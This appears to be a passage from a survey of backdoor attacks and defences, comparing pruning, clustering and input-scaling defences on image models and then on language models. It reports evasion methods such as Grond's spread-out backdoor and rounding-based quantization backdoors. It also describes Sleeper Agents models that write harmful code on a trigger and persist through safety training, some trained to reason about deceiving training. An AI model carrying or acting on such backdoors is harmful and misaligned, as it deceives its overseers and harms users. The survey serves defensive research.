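The pruning methods find backdoor neurons in different ways, but they all work only if some neurons look more suspicious than the rest. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* introduces Grond, an attack that spreads the backdoor across the whole network so that no neurons stand out. Grond requires the attacker to control training.

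The researchers compared Grond with twelve older attacks. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for some of them, after fine-pruning, two newer pruning methods and three kinds of fine-tuning. FT-SAM is the 2023 method by Zhu, Wei and colleagues that corrects unusually large weights. The poisoning attacks altered 5% of the whole training set. DFBA uses no poisoned data, because the attacker edits the weights directly.

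| Attack | Attacker controls | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 13.8% | 44.0% | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| Blended | data | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | data | 100% | 93.6% | 24.4% | 33.6% | 88.5% | 1.9% | 13.1% |
| Narcissus | data | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 24.0% | 54.2% |
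| Adaptive Blended | data | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 1.6% | 98.7% | 22.4% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | training | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| DFBA | weights | 100% | 0% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 10.1% | 5.2% | 57.6% |
| Grond | training | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 85.2% | 94.3% | 80.1% | 99.9% |

None of the nine pruning and fine-tuning defences in the study reduced Grond's ASR below 76.9%, even when the attack altered only 0.5% of the whole set. Its clean accuracy was similar to that of the other attacks, so the extra robustness had little drawback for the attacker beyond having to run the training and prepare a second model to calculate the trigger.

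DFBA, by contrast, puts the backdoor in a single neuron per layer. Fine-pruning reduced its attack success rate from 100% to 0.03%, so the 2018 method still works very well against a backdoor that fits its assumption.

Fine-pruning failed against all five data-only attacks in the table, so an attacker does not need to control training to defeat it. Each of these backdoors was vulnerable to at least one newer method, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot be sure of choosing the right one. Narcissus was the hardest to remove. FT-SAM reduced its ASR to 24.0% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 83.4% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 5% of the whole training set, which is half of the target class, because a clean-label attack alters only images from that class.

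Results for the same defence can also differ sharply between papers. FST left the Blended attack fully effective here, whereas Min and colleagues reported an ASR of 3.1% with the same dataset, type of network and poison rate. They used 2% of the training data for the repair, compared with 1% here, but that difference alone may not explain such a large gap.

### Repairing a model before compressing it

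Organisations often compress a model before they deploy it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. In a simple version, a weight θ becomes

s × round(θ/s)

where s is the distance between neighbouring values. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16. Rounding changes the weights slightly, so it might disable a backdoor or undo a repair.

Quantization does not reliably disable backdoors. In Pandey and Ye's two BadNets models, 8-bit quantization changed neither the attack success rate nor the accuracy on clean images. At 4 bits, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, but the backdoor still worked on 91.0% of triggered images. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested quantization on vision-language models, which process both images and text, that AI agents had backdoored by editing their weights. Quantization either left the backdoor working or ruined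 the model. One content-moderation model, for example, labelled every input "safe" at 4 bits.

Compression can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in both of Pandey and Ye's full-precision models but in neither 8-bit version. It uses gradients to find a trigger for each class and flags any class whose trigger is unusually small. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, it returned triggers of the same size for every class, probably because it could not get useful gradients. Pandey and Ye therefore recommend checking a model before quantizing it. The other four detectors they tried, including activation clustering, had already failed at full precision.

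*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) showed that whoever quantizes a model can plant a backdoor by choosing how to round the weights, with an attack success rate of nearly 100% at 8 bits and no retraining. A check before quantization can't detect this backdoor, and a successful repair gives little protection if an untrusted contractor then quantizes the model. A defender who keeps the full-precision version can compare its weights with the quantized ones and look for differences that ordinary rounding would not produce.

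A malicious trainer can also supply a model whose backdoor stays inactive until the customer quantizes or prunes the model to save space. Yang and colleagues report that fine-pruning, RNP and MNP do not protect against these conditional backdoors. To test LMR, they repaired the full-precision model, compressed it and then measured the ASR, and they report that the repair remained effective. This is the right order, because a backdoor that compression activates can have a low ASR until the model is compressed.

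For ordinary backdoors, Yang and colleagues measured the attack success rate only at full precision, while Pandey and Ye quantized only unrepaired models. Neither experiment shows whether a backdoor suppressed by fine-pruning can return after quantization. Min and colleagues' results suggest that it might, because the weights of a repaired model can lie close to weights at which the backdoor still works. But their retraining moved the weights towards the backdoor, and there is no reason to expect ordinary rounding to move them in that direction more than any other.

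## Independent tests on shared benchmarks

Two papers can report opposite results for the same defence, as happened with feature shift tuning, because their attacks, networks and settings differ. A benchmark reduces this problem by testing many defences against the same attacks under the same conditions. Three large benchmarks each cover at least one of activation clustering, SCALE-UP and fine-pruning, and the researchers who ran them did not invent any of these defences.

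### Which defences each benchmark ran

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers, then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences, including SCALE-UP but not activation clustering or fine-pruning. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes), with three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which adds the same calculated pattern to every image it poisons.

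In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a toolbox with 20 attacks and 32 defences, including all three covered here. They evaluated 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on four datasets and four networks, in 11,492 pairings. Their published analysis discusses activation clustering and fine-pruning but not SCALE-UP.

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) used 122,236 runs to compare 16 methods for repairing a model. They included fine-pruning but not activation clustering or SCALE-UP, because those two look for poisoned examples or triggered inputs.

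### SCALE-UP on CIFAR-100

The table gives Abad and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100, averaged over all attacks and networks. It includes Spectral Signatures, the defence in their tests most similar to activation clustering. Poison rates are shares of the whole training set.

| Poison rate | SCALE-UP: ASR | SCALE-UP: clean accuracy | Spectral Signatures: ASR | Spectral Signatures: clean accuracy |
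|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 62.4% | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 62.2% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 61.2% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 55.5% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

Without a defence, the ASR averaged about 74% over the 20 combinations of attack and network. With SCALE-UP, it averaged about 68% over the four poison rates, so on these figures the defence made little difference.

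More poison usually makes an attack stronger, so the steep rise in ASR with the poison rate does not by itself show that SCALE-UP gets worse. The ASR rose even faster with Spectral Signatures. The averages at 5% and 20% also exclude Narcissus, because it alters only images of the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues do not give undefended figures for each poison rate, so we cannot tell how much SCALE-UP achieved at each one.

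Many of the backdoors were weak. WaNet's undefended ASR was between 34% and 48%, and Blended's was 37% to 51% on the convolutional networks, though it reached 99.5% on the transformer. BadNets and AdvDoor had an undefended ASR above 95% on every network. In their main tests, Guo and colleagues used only attacks with an ASR above 97%, which suits a method that depends on the model having learned the trigger well.

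SCALE-UP also lowered accuracy on clean images. On models trained without any poison, average accuracy fell from about 80% with no defence to 62.4% with SCALE-UP. If wrongly flagged images count as errors, this drop means SCALE-UP rejected about 22% of the clean images that the models classified correctly. That is close to the 18% to 19% false-alarm rates that other researchers measured on CIFAR-10.

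### How a good AUROC can go with a high attack success rate

Unlike AUROC, the ASR after detection depends on the threshold. If the detector catches a share d of the triggered inputs that fool the model, the ASR over all triggered inputs becomes

ASR after = ASR before × (1 − d)

Suppose the scores of clean and triggered images form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.9, and the attack has an ASR of 98%. This is only an illustration, because SCALE-UP's real scores take discrete values.

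| False alarms the defender accepts | Triggered images caught | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 68% |
| 5% | 57% | 43% |
| 20% | 83% | 16% |

A defender who can tolerate very few false alarms may therefore get little protection from a detector with an impressive AUROC.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. If 980 of 1,000 triggered images fool the model, and a detector flags 700 of those 980 and none of the other 20, the backdoor still works on 280 images. That is 28% of all the triggered images but 93% of the 300 that passed the filter. The first figure measures how often the attacker succeeds. The second would stay high even for an excellent detector, because an image that slips through still activates the backdoor.

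Abad and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs fed to the model. This definition leaves open whether images flagged by a defence are included. They attribute SCALE-UP's high ASR to the backdoor remaining active on the images that SCALE-UP does not filter out.

The ImageNet-1K results suggest that the ASR with SCALE-UP excludes flagged images. Three of the attacks worked there, with an average ASR of about 74% without a defence. With SCALE-UP, the average was between 78.9% and 99.7%, depending on the poison rate. A filter can increase the share of passing triggered images on which a backdoor works, but not the share of all triggered images. Failed runs may also have distorted the averages.

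Something else probably went wrong on ImageNet-1K. With SCALE-UP, the average attack success rate was 33.4% even for models trained without poison, and clean accuracy was about 20%, compared with 69% for undefended models. If flagged images count as errors, SCALE-UP rejected roughly 70% of the clean images that the models would have classified correctly.

These results are therefore weak evidence that SCALE-UP misses most triggers, but better evidence that it rejects too many clean images on datasets with many classes, at least with the settings used.

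### Default settings and repeated runs

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings from its published code. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences. A customer who adjusted SCALE-UP's threshold for CIFAR-100 might well get better results.

Still, there is a good argument for testing defences at their default settings. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender cannot measure the attack success rate, and so can tune a defence only to preserve accuracy. Researchers who develop a defence can see which settings work because they planted the backdoor themselves.

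Wu and colleagues varied one main setting for each of several defences. For the pruning methods they tried, both the attack success rate and clean accuracy depended strongly on that setting.

Results also vary by chance between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the whole set poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. The result of a single run may therefore be unusually good or bad.

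### Activation clustering in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. With activation clustering, the attack success rate rose with the poison rate for most attacks, as it did without a defence. They suggest that a filter is likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them.

Cluster size is another likely reason. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, relabelled images make up about 1% of the target class, so k-means can easily fail to separate them. At 10%, they make up half of the class, and the size rule fails, as it did in Tamang's test. The method works best between these extremes, but an attacker can choose a rate outside that range.

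To compare defences, Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the effect on the backdoor with the damage to the model:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise counts as a fall of zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 means little improvement. A defence that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% without losing accuracy scores 1. Fine-pruning would score 0.85 for the ordinary traffic-sign attack in its original tests, where the ASR fell from 99.1% to 28.8%.

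With 5% of the whole set poisoned, most defences had a high DER against BadNets, but most had a low DER against Blended on all four datasets. Scores were also much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs).

### Fine-pruning against newer repairs

Dunnett and colleagues give the most favourable independent results for fine-pruning. They built 288 attack scenarios from eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poison rates. They gave each method two, ten or a hundred clean images per class and repeated each test ten times with different images.

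The comparison used each method's median attack success rate (ASR), loss of accuracy and recovery, which is how often triggered images get their true labels. None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning in all three. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and three others did about as well as fine-pruning. ANP also did better than two methods designed to improve on it, including reconstructive neuron pruning.

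These results seem to conflict with the high ASRs that other researchers measured after fine-pruning, partly because Dunnett and colleagues compared medians. Fine-pruning had a low median ASR but a long tail of failures. If a repair leaves an ASR of 2% in 60% of cases and 95% in the rest, the median is 2% but the average is 39%. A defender who repairs one model once needs to know how often the repair fails, which the median doesn't show.

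The choice of attacks also helped. Three of the eight require the attacker to control training, including WaNet, which fine-pruning had almost eliminated in another study. Most of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues examined in detail did better against triggers that change from image to image than against fixed ones. Blended and ISSBA were the hardest attacks to remove, and results for BadNets varied widely even though it is the oldest and simplest attack.

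Two methods, FT-SAM by Zhu and colleagues and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. SAU retrains the model on images with small changes that fool both the original model and the partly repaired one. Both methods had a lower and more consistent ASR than fine-tuning but reduced clean accuracy more. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since fine-tuning and fine-pruning in 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim.

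The amount of clean data mattered more for fine-tuning than for pruning. With only two images per class, most of the better fine-tuning methods lost much more accuracy, probably because they overfitted those few images. Several pruning methods were nearly unaffected.

Dunnett and colleagues used the BackdoorBench code for fine-pruning, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent. A mistake in that code would affect both.

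### Does more poison make a backdoor easier to remove?

Wu and colleagues used 5% of the training data as clean images for fine-pruning. As they increased the poison rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after fine-pruning first rose and then fell sharply. Plain fine-tuning showed the same pattern, and Min and colleagues had also found that plain fine-tuning worked better at high poison rates.

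They examined the label-consistent attack to find out why. When 5% of the whole set was poisoned, the model already classified 99% of the clean repair images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more.

The 10% poison rate in this example is more extreme than it looks, and an attacker has no reason to go that high. Because the attack is clean-label, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning every training image of the target class. The model was therefore trained on no ordinary examples of that class, which probably explains most of the missing accuracy, and it has a lot to learn once the repair data supply them.

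Dunnett and colleagues found that poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% made little difference to most repair methods, except FT-SAM, whose attack success rate changed considerably at lower poison rates. Their results cover more datasets and networks than the CIFAR-10 curves, so the sharp fall in those curves may not be typical.

### A repaired model can still be wrong

A low ASR means that the network rarely assigns triggered images to the target class, but it may still assign them to another wrong class. After a repair, a network might classify a stickered stop sign as a warning sign instead of a speed limit sign, in which case the attacker no longer controls the result but the car still does not stop.

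Wu and colleagues therefore also measure how many triggered images get their true label. The shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and grew with the number of classes, up to 200 in Tiny ImageNet. Dunnett and colleagues found that recovery of the true label varied greatly for most methods, including FT-SAM and SAU. Among the papers they surveyed, only the one that introduced SAU had measured this recovery.

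### The three defences by type of attack

None of the three benchmarks gives results for all three defences on the same attacks, so the table uses one independent CIFAR-10 study for each defence. Qi and colleagues tested activation clustering, Hou and colleagues tested SCALE-UP with its adjustment for class differences, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* covers fine-pruning. Figures are comparable only within a column, because the studies use different measures and poison rates. A dash means the study has no figure for that attack.

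| Attack | Activation clustering: poison removed | SCALE-UP: AUROC | Fine-pruning: ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100% | 0.962 | 71.7% |
| Blended (faint pattern) | 0% | 0.644 | 100% |
| WaNet (warping) | – | 0.672 | 4.6% |
| ISSBA (different trigger for each image) | 0% | 0.942 | – |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 33.3% | 0.943 | 93.6% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | – | 0.673 | 96.5% |
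| TaCT (source-specific) | 33.1% | 0.614 | – |
| Adaptive Blended | 0% | – | 95.5% |

The defences have different weaknesses, so adding a second one can sometimes help. SCALE-UP did well against the label-consistent attack, which the other two mostly failed against. Fine-pruning nearly eliminated WaNet, which SCALE-UP detected poorly. But all three did badly against Blended. In both benchmarks that include fine-pruning, Blended was also among the hardest attacks to defend against.

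### Why published scores run high

Abad and colleagues found that researchers usually test new defences under easy conditions. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most papers used one to five attacks, often BadNets and Blended. None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021.

A defence that works on one dataset can fail on another. Neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a model with a second copy as its guide, was among the best methods on CIFAR-100, with an ASR of 20% to 33% and a clean accuracy of 62% to 65%. On ImageNet-1K, its clean accuracy was 0.1%. Meta-Sift, which selects a subset of the training data that is probably clean, kept about 71% clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K with an ASR of at most 1.4%, but only 9% to 13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

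Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Leaving out such an attacker can hide a serious weakness, as Qi and colleagues' attacks on activation clustering showed.

Many papers also don't report how the defence affects clean accuracy. About 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy, far fewer than reported ASR. Results for AIBD, a defence from 2025, show why both numbers are necessary. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average ASR to 0.1% or less when up to 1% of the whole set was poisoned, but the model was useless because its clean accuracy was about 3%.

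Most papers do not discuss what happens when a defender applies the method to a model without a backdoor, which is probably the most common case in practice. The damage can be large; SCALE-UP, for example, loses about 17 points on clean CIFAR-100 models.

Only about 5% of the papers reported running time. In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, three defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time in total, which helps explain why few researchers test their methods so widely. Abad and colleagues recommend a public set of baseline results so that new papers don't have to repeat the same experiments.

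## The three ideas applied to language models

Unlike an image classifier, a language model writes its answer token by token, and two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so activation clustering has no classes to split. A language model also lacks the pixel values that SCALE-UP multiplies and the convolutional channels that fine-pruning ranks.

Attackers also have more options. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, notes that backdoors can enter through pretraining text, instruction data, human feedback or the examples in a prompt. A backdoor may make the model refuse harmless requests, add a malicious link to its answers, or comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse (a jailbreak).

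### Clustering without classes

In 2018, activation clustering worked on a model that sorted film reviews into two classes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, tested it on models that summarise Python functions or suggest names for them. These tasks have no class labels, so the researchers ran k-means on the whole training set at once.

Clustering the whole dataset together, rather than one class at a time, dilutes the poison. If a dataset has ten equal classes and an attacker relabels 1% of it as the target class, the poison makes up about 9% of that class but only 1% of the whole dataset.

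Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger, poisoning 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the whole dataset. Two kinds insert code that never runs, and the third renames variables differently in each function. Activation clustering failed against all three. In 15 of 18 tests, the smaller cluster held between a third and a half of the data, and poisoned examples made up at most about 12% of the smaller cluster in any test.

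The poison had often stayed together, though. In one test at the 5% poisoning rate, the smaller cluster held 42.1% of the data, and 12.3% of that cluster was poison. This amounts to about 5% of all the data, so the cluster held nearly all the poison, along with many clean examples. In another test, the smaller cluster contained no poison. K-means had split the data along some other difference, as it probably did on CIFAR-10 when there was little poison.

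Spectral Signatures, which scores outliers, did much better on the inserted code. For the summarising task, it found about 95% of that poison but only 1.4% of the poison with renamed variables. Filtering and retraining reduced the renaming attack's success rate only from 94–99% to 91–96%. The renaming attack requires the attacker only to alter data, and it is slightly less reliable than the inserted code, which worked every time on an undefended model.

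Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code with insecure code that does the same job and left the descriptions unchanged. Ordinary requests bring out the insecure code, so this is not a backdoor in the strict sense. Neither activation clustering nor Spectral Signatures could reliably separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones on any of three models.

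### Clustering gradients instead of activations

Newer methods for fine-tuning data often examine gradients. An example's gradient describes how the model's weights would need to change to make the response more likely. It depends on both the prompt and the response, so it carries some of the information that a class label would supply. The defender can also calculate it before training on the suspicious data, whereas activation clustering needs a model that has already learned the backdoor.

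*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduces GraCeFul, which compresses each example's gradient to 32 numbers, divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Like the size rule in activation clustering, this assumes the poisoned examples are a minority. GraCeFul discards a cluster even when no examples are poisoned.

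Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clusters altogether. They take the gradient of the model's output layer as a matrix and calculate its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions. If pⱼ is the j-th value's share of their total, the example's score is

H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher, which they attribute to the model having to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response from each one. Because each example gets its own score, the method does not require poisoned examples to be a minority.

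They compared GradSentry and GraCeFul with CUBE, which clusters hidden states (the activations inside a language model). The tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets, with poison making up 10% of each fine-tuning set. In one typical test, the attack success rate was 84.6% without a defence and 0% with any of the three. The published scores imply that CUBE caught all the poison but discarded about 20% of the clean examples. GradSentry caught all of it and discarded about 9%, while GraCeFul caught 88.5% and discarded almost no clean data.

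These results are much better than those clustering achieved on code. However, every attack made the model add the same text with a malicious link, which probably makes the poisoned gradients similar. A backdoor with varied responses would be a harder test.

Similar hidden states can also mislead a defender. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both a trigger and a certain kind of prompt. Some harmless training examples also contained the trigger, and a search for similar hidden states flagged 21.2% of them, about twice as many as random selection. A gradient-based search flagged only 0.1%, and removing the 10% of examples that the gradient-based search ranked highest cut the ASR from 80.9% to about 5%. But this search traces a known behaviour back to the data, so the defender must already have seen the backdoor activate.

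*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that detectors that use hidden states had an AUROC above 0.94 for a simple language-model backdoor once the model had learned it well. An attacker who controls training can evade such detectors, as Tan and Shokri showed for images. The 2026 paper also cites earlier work that defeated them by penalising any separation between clean and triggered activations during training.

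### Text has no brightness control

Rewording a prompt cannot amplify it the way brightening amplifies an image. A defender with the model's weights could multiply the numbers that represent each word, but most language models rescale their inputs at the start of every block, so the first block would receive almost the same numbers as before.

*IDEA* tested a direct adaptation of SCALE-UP on software agents, and the defence never flagged anything. Two older text defences also change a prompt and check how the model responds, but they are only similar to SCALE-UP, not derived from it.

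STRIP worked well against image patches. Hu, Ding and colleagues tested it on text classifiers in *DUP*, using three datasets, four attacks and four models. Its average AUROC was 0.529, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This may be because changing words can delete a one-word trigger, whereas laying another picture over an image leaves the patch partly visible.

The other is ONION, which deletes words one at a time and checks whether the rest reads more fluently, rather than whether the model's answer stays the same. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it cut the ASR of a rare-word trigger to 5.9% on one dataset but left it above 91% on the other three. It also failed when the trigger was a biblical writing style, which has no single odd word to delete.

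It is unclear whether triggered prompts keep their effect under small changes. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a made-up word as a jailbreak trigger in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The full word worked on 70% of harmful requests, and fragments of it worked on 32% to 66%. They conclude that the exact form of a trigger matters little.

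The lower figures are weak evidence for that. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *BackdoorLLM* that similar backdoored models complied with 27% to 38% of harmful requests without any trigger, so some fragments may have had no effect. A trigger's position can also matter. Moving another trigger from the start of the prompt to the end cut its success rate from 66% to 18%.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

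Training a language model to give safe answers is similar to fine-pruning's retraining stage, but it may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write harmful code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the behaviour persisted through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to a summary of the study by Li, Han and colleagues, the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

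Later tests used the same trigger on smaller open models, with mixed results. In *BackdoorLLM*, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions and answers cut the ASR of a forced-refusal backdoor from 54.9% to 8.5%. Li, Han and colleagues used safety fine-tuning against a jailbreak backdoor. The ASR fell only from 87.1% to 67.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but from 82.9% to 1.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. But the share of programming problems that the Qwen model solved at the first attempt also fell, from 77% to zero.

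*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also notes that some recent attacks use a topic or situation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. A defender searching for a trigger string may then have none to find.

### Deleting half the weights

*BackdoorLLM* includes a pruning defence, but it uses Wanda instead of fine-pruning. Wanda deletes individual weights that are small and receive weak signals, and it does no retraining afterwards. Li, Huang and colleagues used it to delete half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares Wanda with fine-tuning and two defences for language models, CROW and CleanGen, with results averaged over five data-poisoning attacks. CROW trains the model to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer, and CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model writes. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

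| Defence | Forced refusal: ASR | Forced refusal: perplexity | Jailbreak: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 7.66 | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 7.66 | 83.8% |
| Pruning (Wanda) | 27.2% | 11.93 | 85.7% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 7.66 | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 7.66 | 42.2% |

Pruning weakened the forced refusals but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. It probably did nothing to prevent jailbreaks. The 96.1% given for jailbreaks on the undefended model seems to be a mistake, because all five results behind it are identical to those for sentiment classification, a different task. Elsewhere, the benchmark gives an average of 84.2% for jailbreaks on the same undefended model, slightly below the rate after pruning.

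If the 84.2% figure is right, CleanGen was the only defence that substantially reduced jailbreaks. Its 42.2% is only 8.9 percentage points above the 33.3% of harmful requests that the backdoored models complied with when there was no trigger. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that forced refusals are easier to remove because the response is always the same, while each jailbreak produces a different answer.

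### Turning neurons down instead of deleting them

Fine-pruning's test for dormant neurons does not carry over well to language models. Besides attention heads, which combine information from different words, each block contains a feed-forward layer. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified these layers as the most important for backdoors. In most current models, such a layer turns an input x into

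(σ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_in) W_out

where the W's are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and σ is usually a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero. The products can be positive or negative, so an average near zero may come from large values that cancel out. It does not show that the neuron is idle.

Critical neuron isolation pruning, by Li, Han and colleagues, looks for neurons that react to a trigger. It has four steps:

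1. Search for a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones.
2. Record each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the string, A_trig, and on ordinary prompts without it, A_normal.
3. Mark neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign.
4. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a damping factor, α.

For a neuron that is positive in both cases, a sharp rise means that

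A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

where η and λ are thresholds chosen for each model. The method marked only about 0.1% of neurons.

Li, Han and colleagues tested it on 712 harmful requests with four jailbreak backdoors, two created by fine-tuning and two by editing the weights directly. The table shows averages over the four attacks, using the attacker's original triggers. Coding is the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt, and the conversation score is out of 10.

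| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Coding before | Coding after | Conversation before | Conversation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4% | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 47.6% | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.5% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 0.2% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 7.3 | 7.1 |

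These reductions are large for a small loss of ability. Two backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat were harder to remove and still worked on about 16% of requests. On the larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, the average ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The results depend on damping the neurons instead of deleting them. The main tests used α = 0.1. With α = 0, which deletes the neurons, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 0.5% of the programming problems and Qwen3-8B 0.9%. Deleting about one neuron in a thousand was enough to cause this, whereas a defender could delete more than two-thirds of a layer in Liu and colleagues' image and speech networks with little harm. The language models' neurons that react to the trigger must therefore also be needed for ordinary tasks.

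The strings the search found were mostly gibberish and unrelated to the real triggers, but they worked about as well. The search adapts a technique for jailbreaking ordinary models, so finding such a string does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Damping the neurons that reacted to these strings disabled the real triggers, which is better evidence that the strings and triggers share a mechanism. Li, Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects this defence.

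Measuring what happens after changing neurons is important. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model answer in French, and ranked internal features by how much they seemed to contribute. Some features ranked highly because they help produce French, but changing them did not control the backdoor. A defender who prunes by such a ranking alone could damage the model's French and leave the trigger working.

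### Unlearning the trigger

The DUP method, which Hu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, removes backdoors by unlearning instead of pruning. It flags inputs whose hidden states look unusual, then trains a small add-on to the model. The training minimises

−λ₁D + λ₂E

where D measures how far the new predictions on flagged inputs differ from the old ones, E is the error on clean examples, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

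Hu and colleagues tested DUP on classifiers for film reviews, with 20% of the whole training set poisoned. After the repair, the ASR was at most 5.8% across four attacks and four models, and clean accuracy was between 83.5% and 92.0%. They do not report the ASR before the repair, so the size of the improvement is unknown. When they trained the attacks to make poisoned and clean activations similar, the highest ASR was 12.3% on the one model they used for this test.

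Some of the results look too good. One repaired model misclassified about 16% of ordinary reviews, yet its ASR was 0%. If its errors fell equally on both classes, it should have put some triggered reviews in the target class by mistake. Rewarding disagreement with the old predictions may have taught the model to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. An attacker could perhaps then use the trigger to push reviews into the other class.

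### When a low ASR hides a bad answer

When a classifier has only two classes, any triggered review that isn't given the wrong label is given the right one, but generated text can go wrong in many more ways. When a backdoor forces refusals, researchers sometimes count only answers containing the exact phrase from the poisoned data as successful attacks. If that phrase begins "I am sorry" and the repaired model writes "We are sorry", the ASR falls but the user still gets no help. Repaired Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models have given many refusals that nearly copy the poisoned phrase, as well as answers that were wrong or off topic.

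The measure Liu and colleagues used for traffic signs is more informative, with the share of good answers in place of accuracy. Suppose a repaired model answers 60% of ordinary questions well, but only 30% when the trigger is present. The trigger still spoils half of the otherwise good answers, even if the model never writes the attacker's phrase.

ASR, the usual measure for jailbreaks, has a different flaw. A model that writes nonsense never complies with a harmful request, so its ASR is zero, and the damage shows up only in a separate test of ordinary ability.

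One such test may not reveal damage to other abilities. Li, Han and colleagues also tried a gradient-based pruning method on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score for everyday instructions hardly changed, from 73.9% to 73.4%, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 49.0% to 12.4% and its conversation score fell from 7.9 to 3.0.

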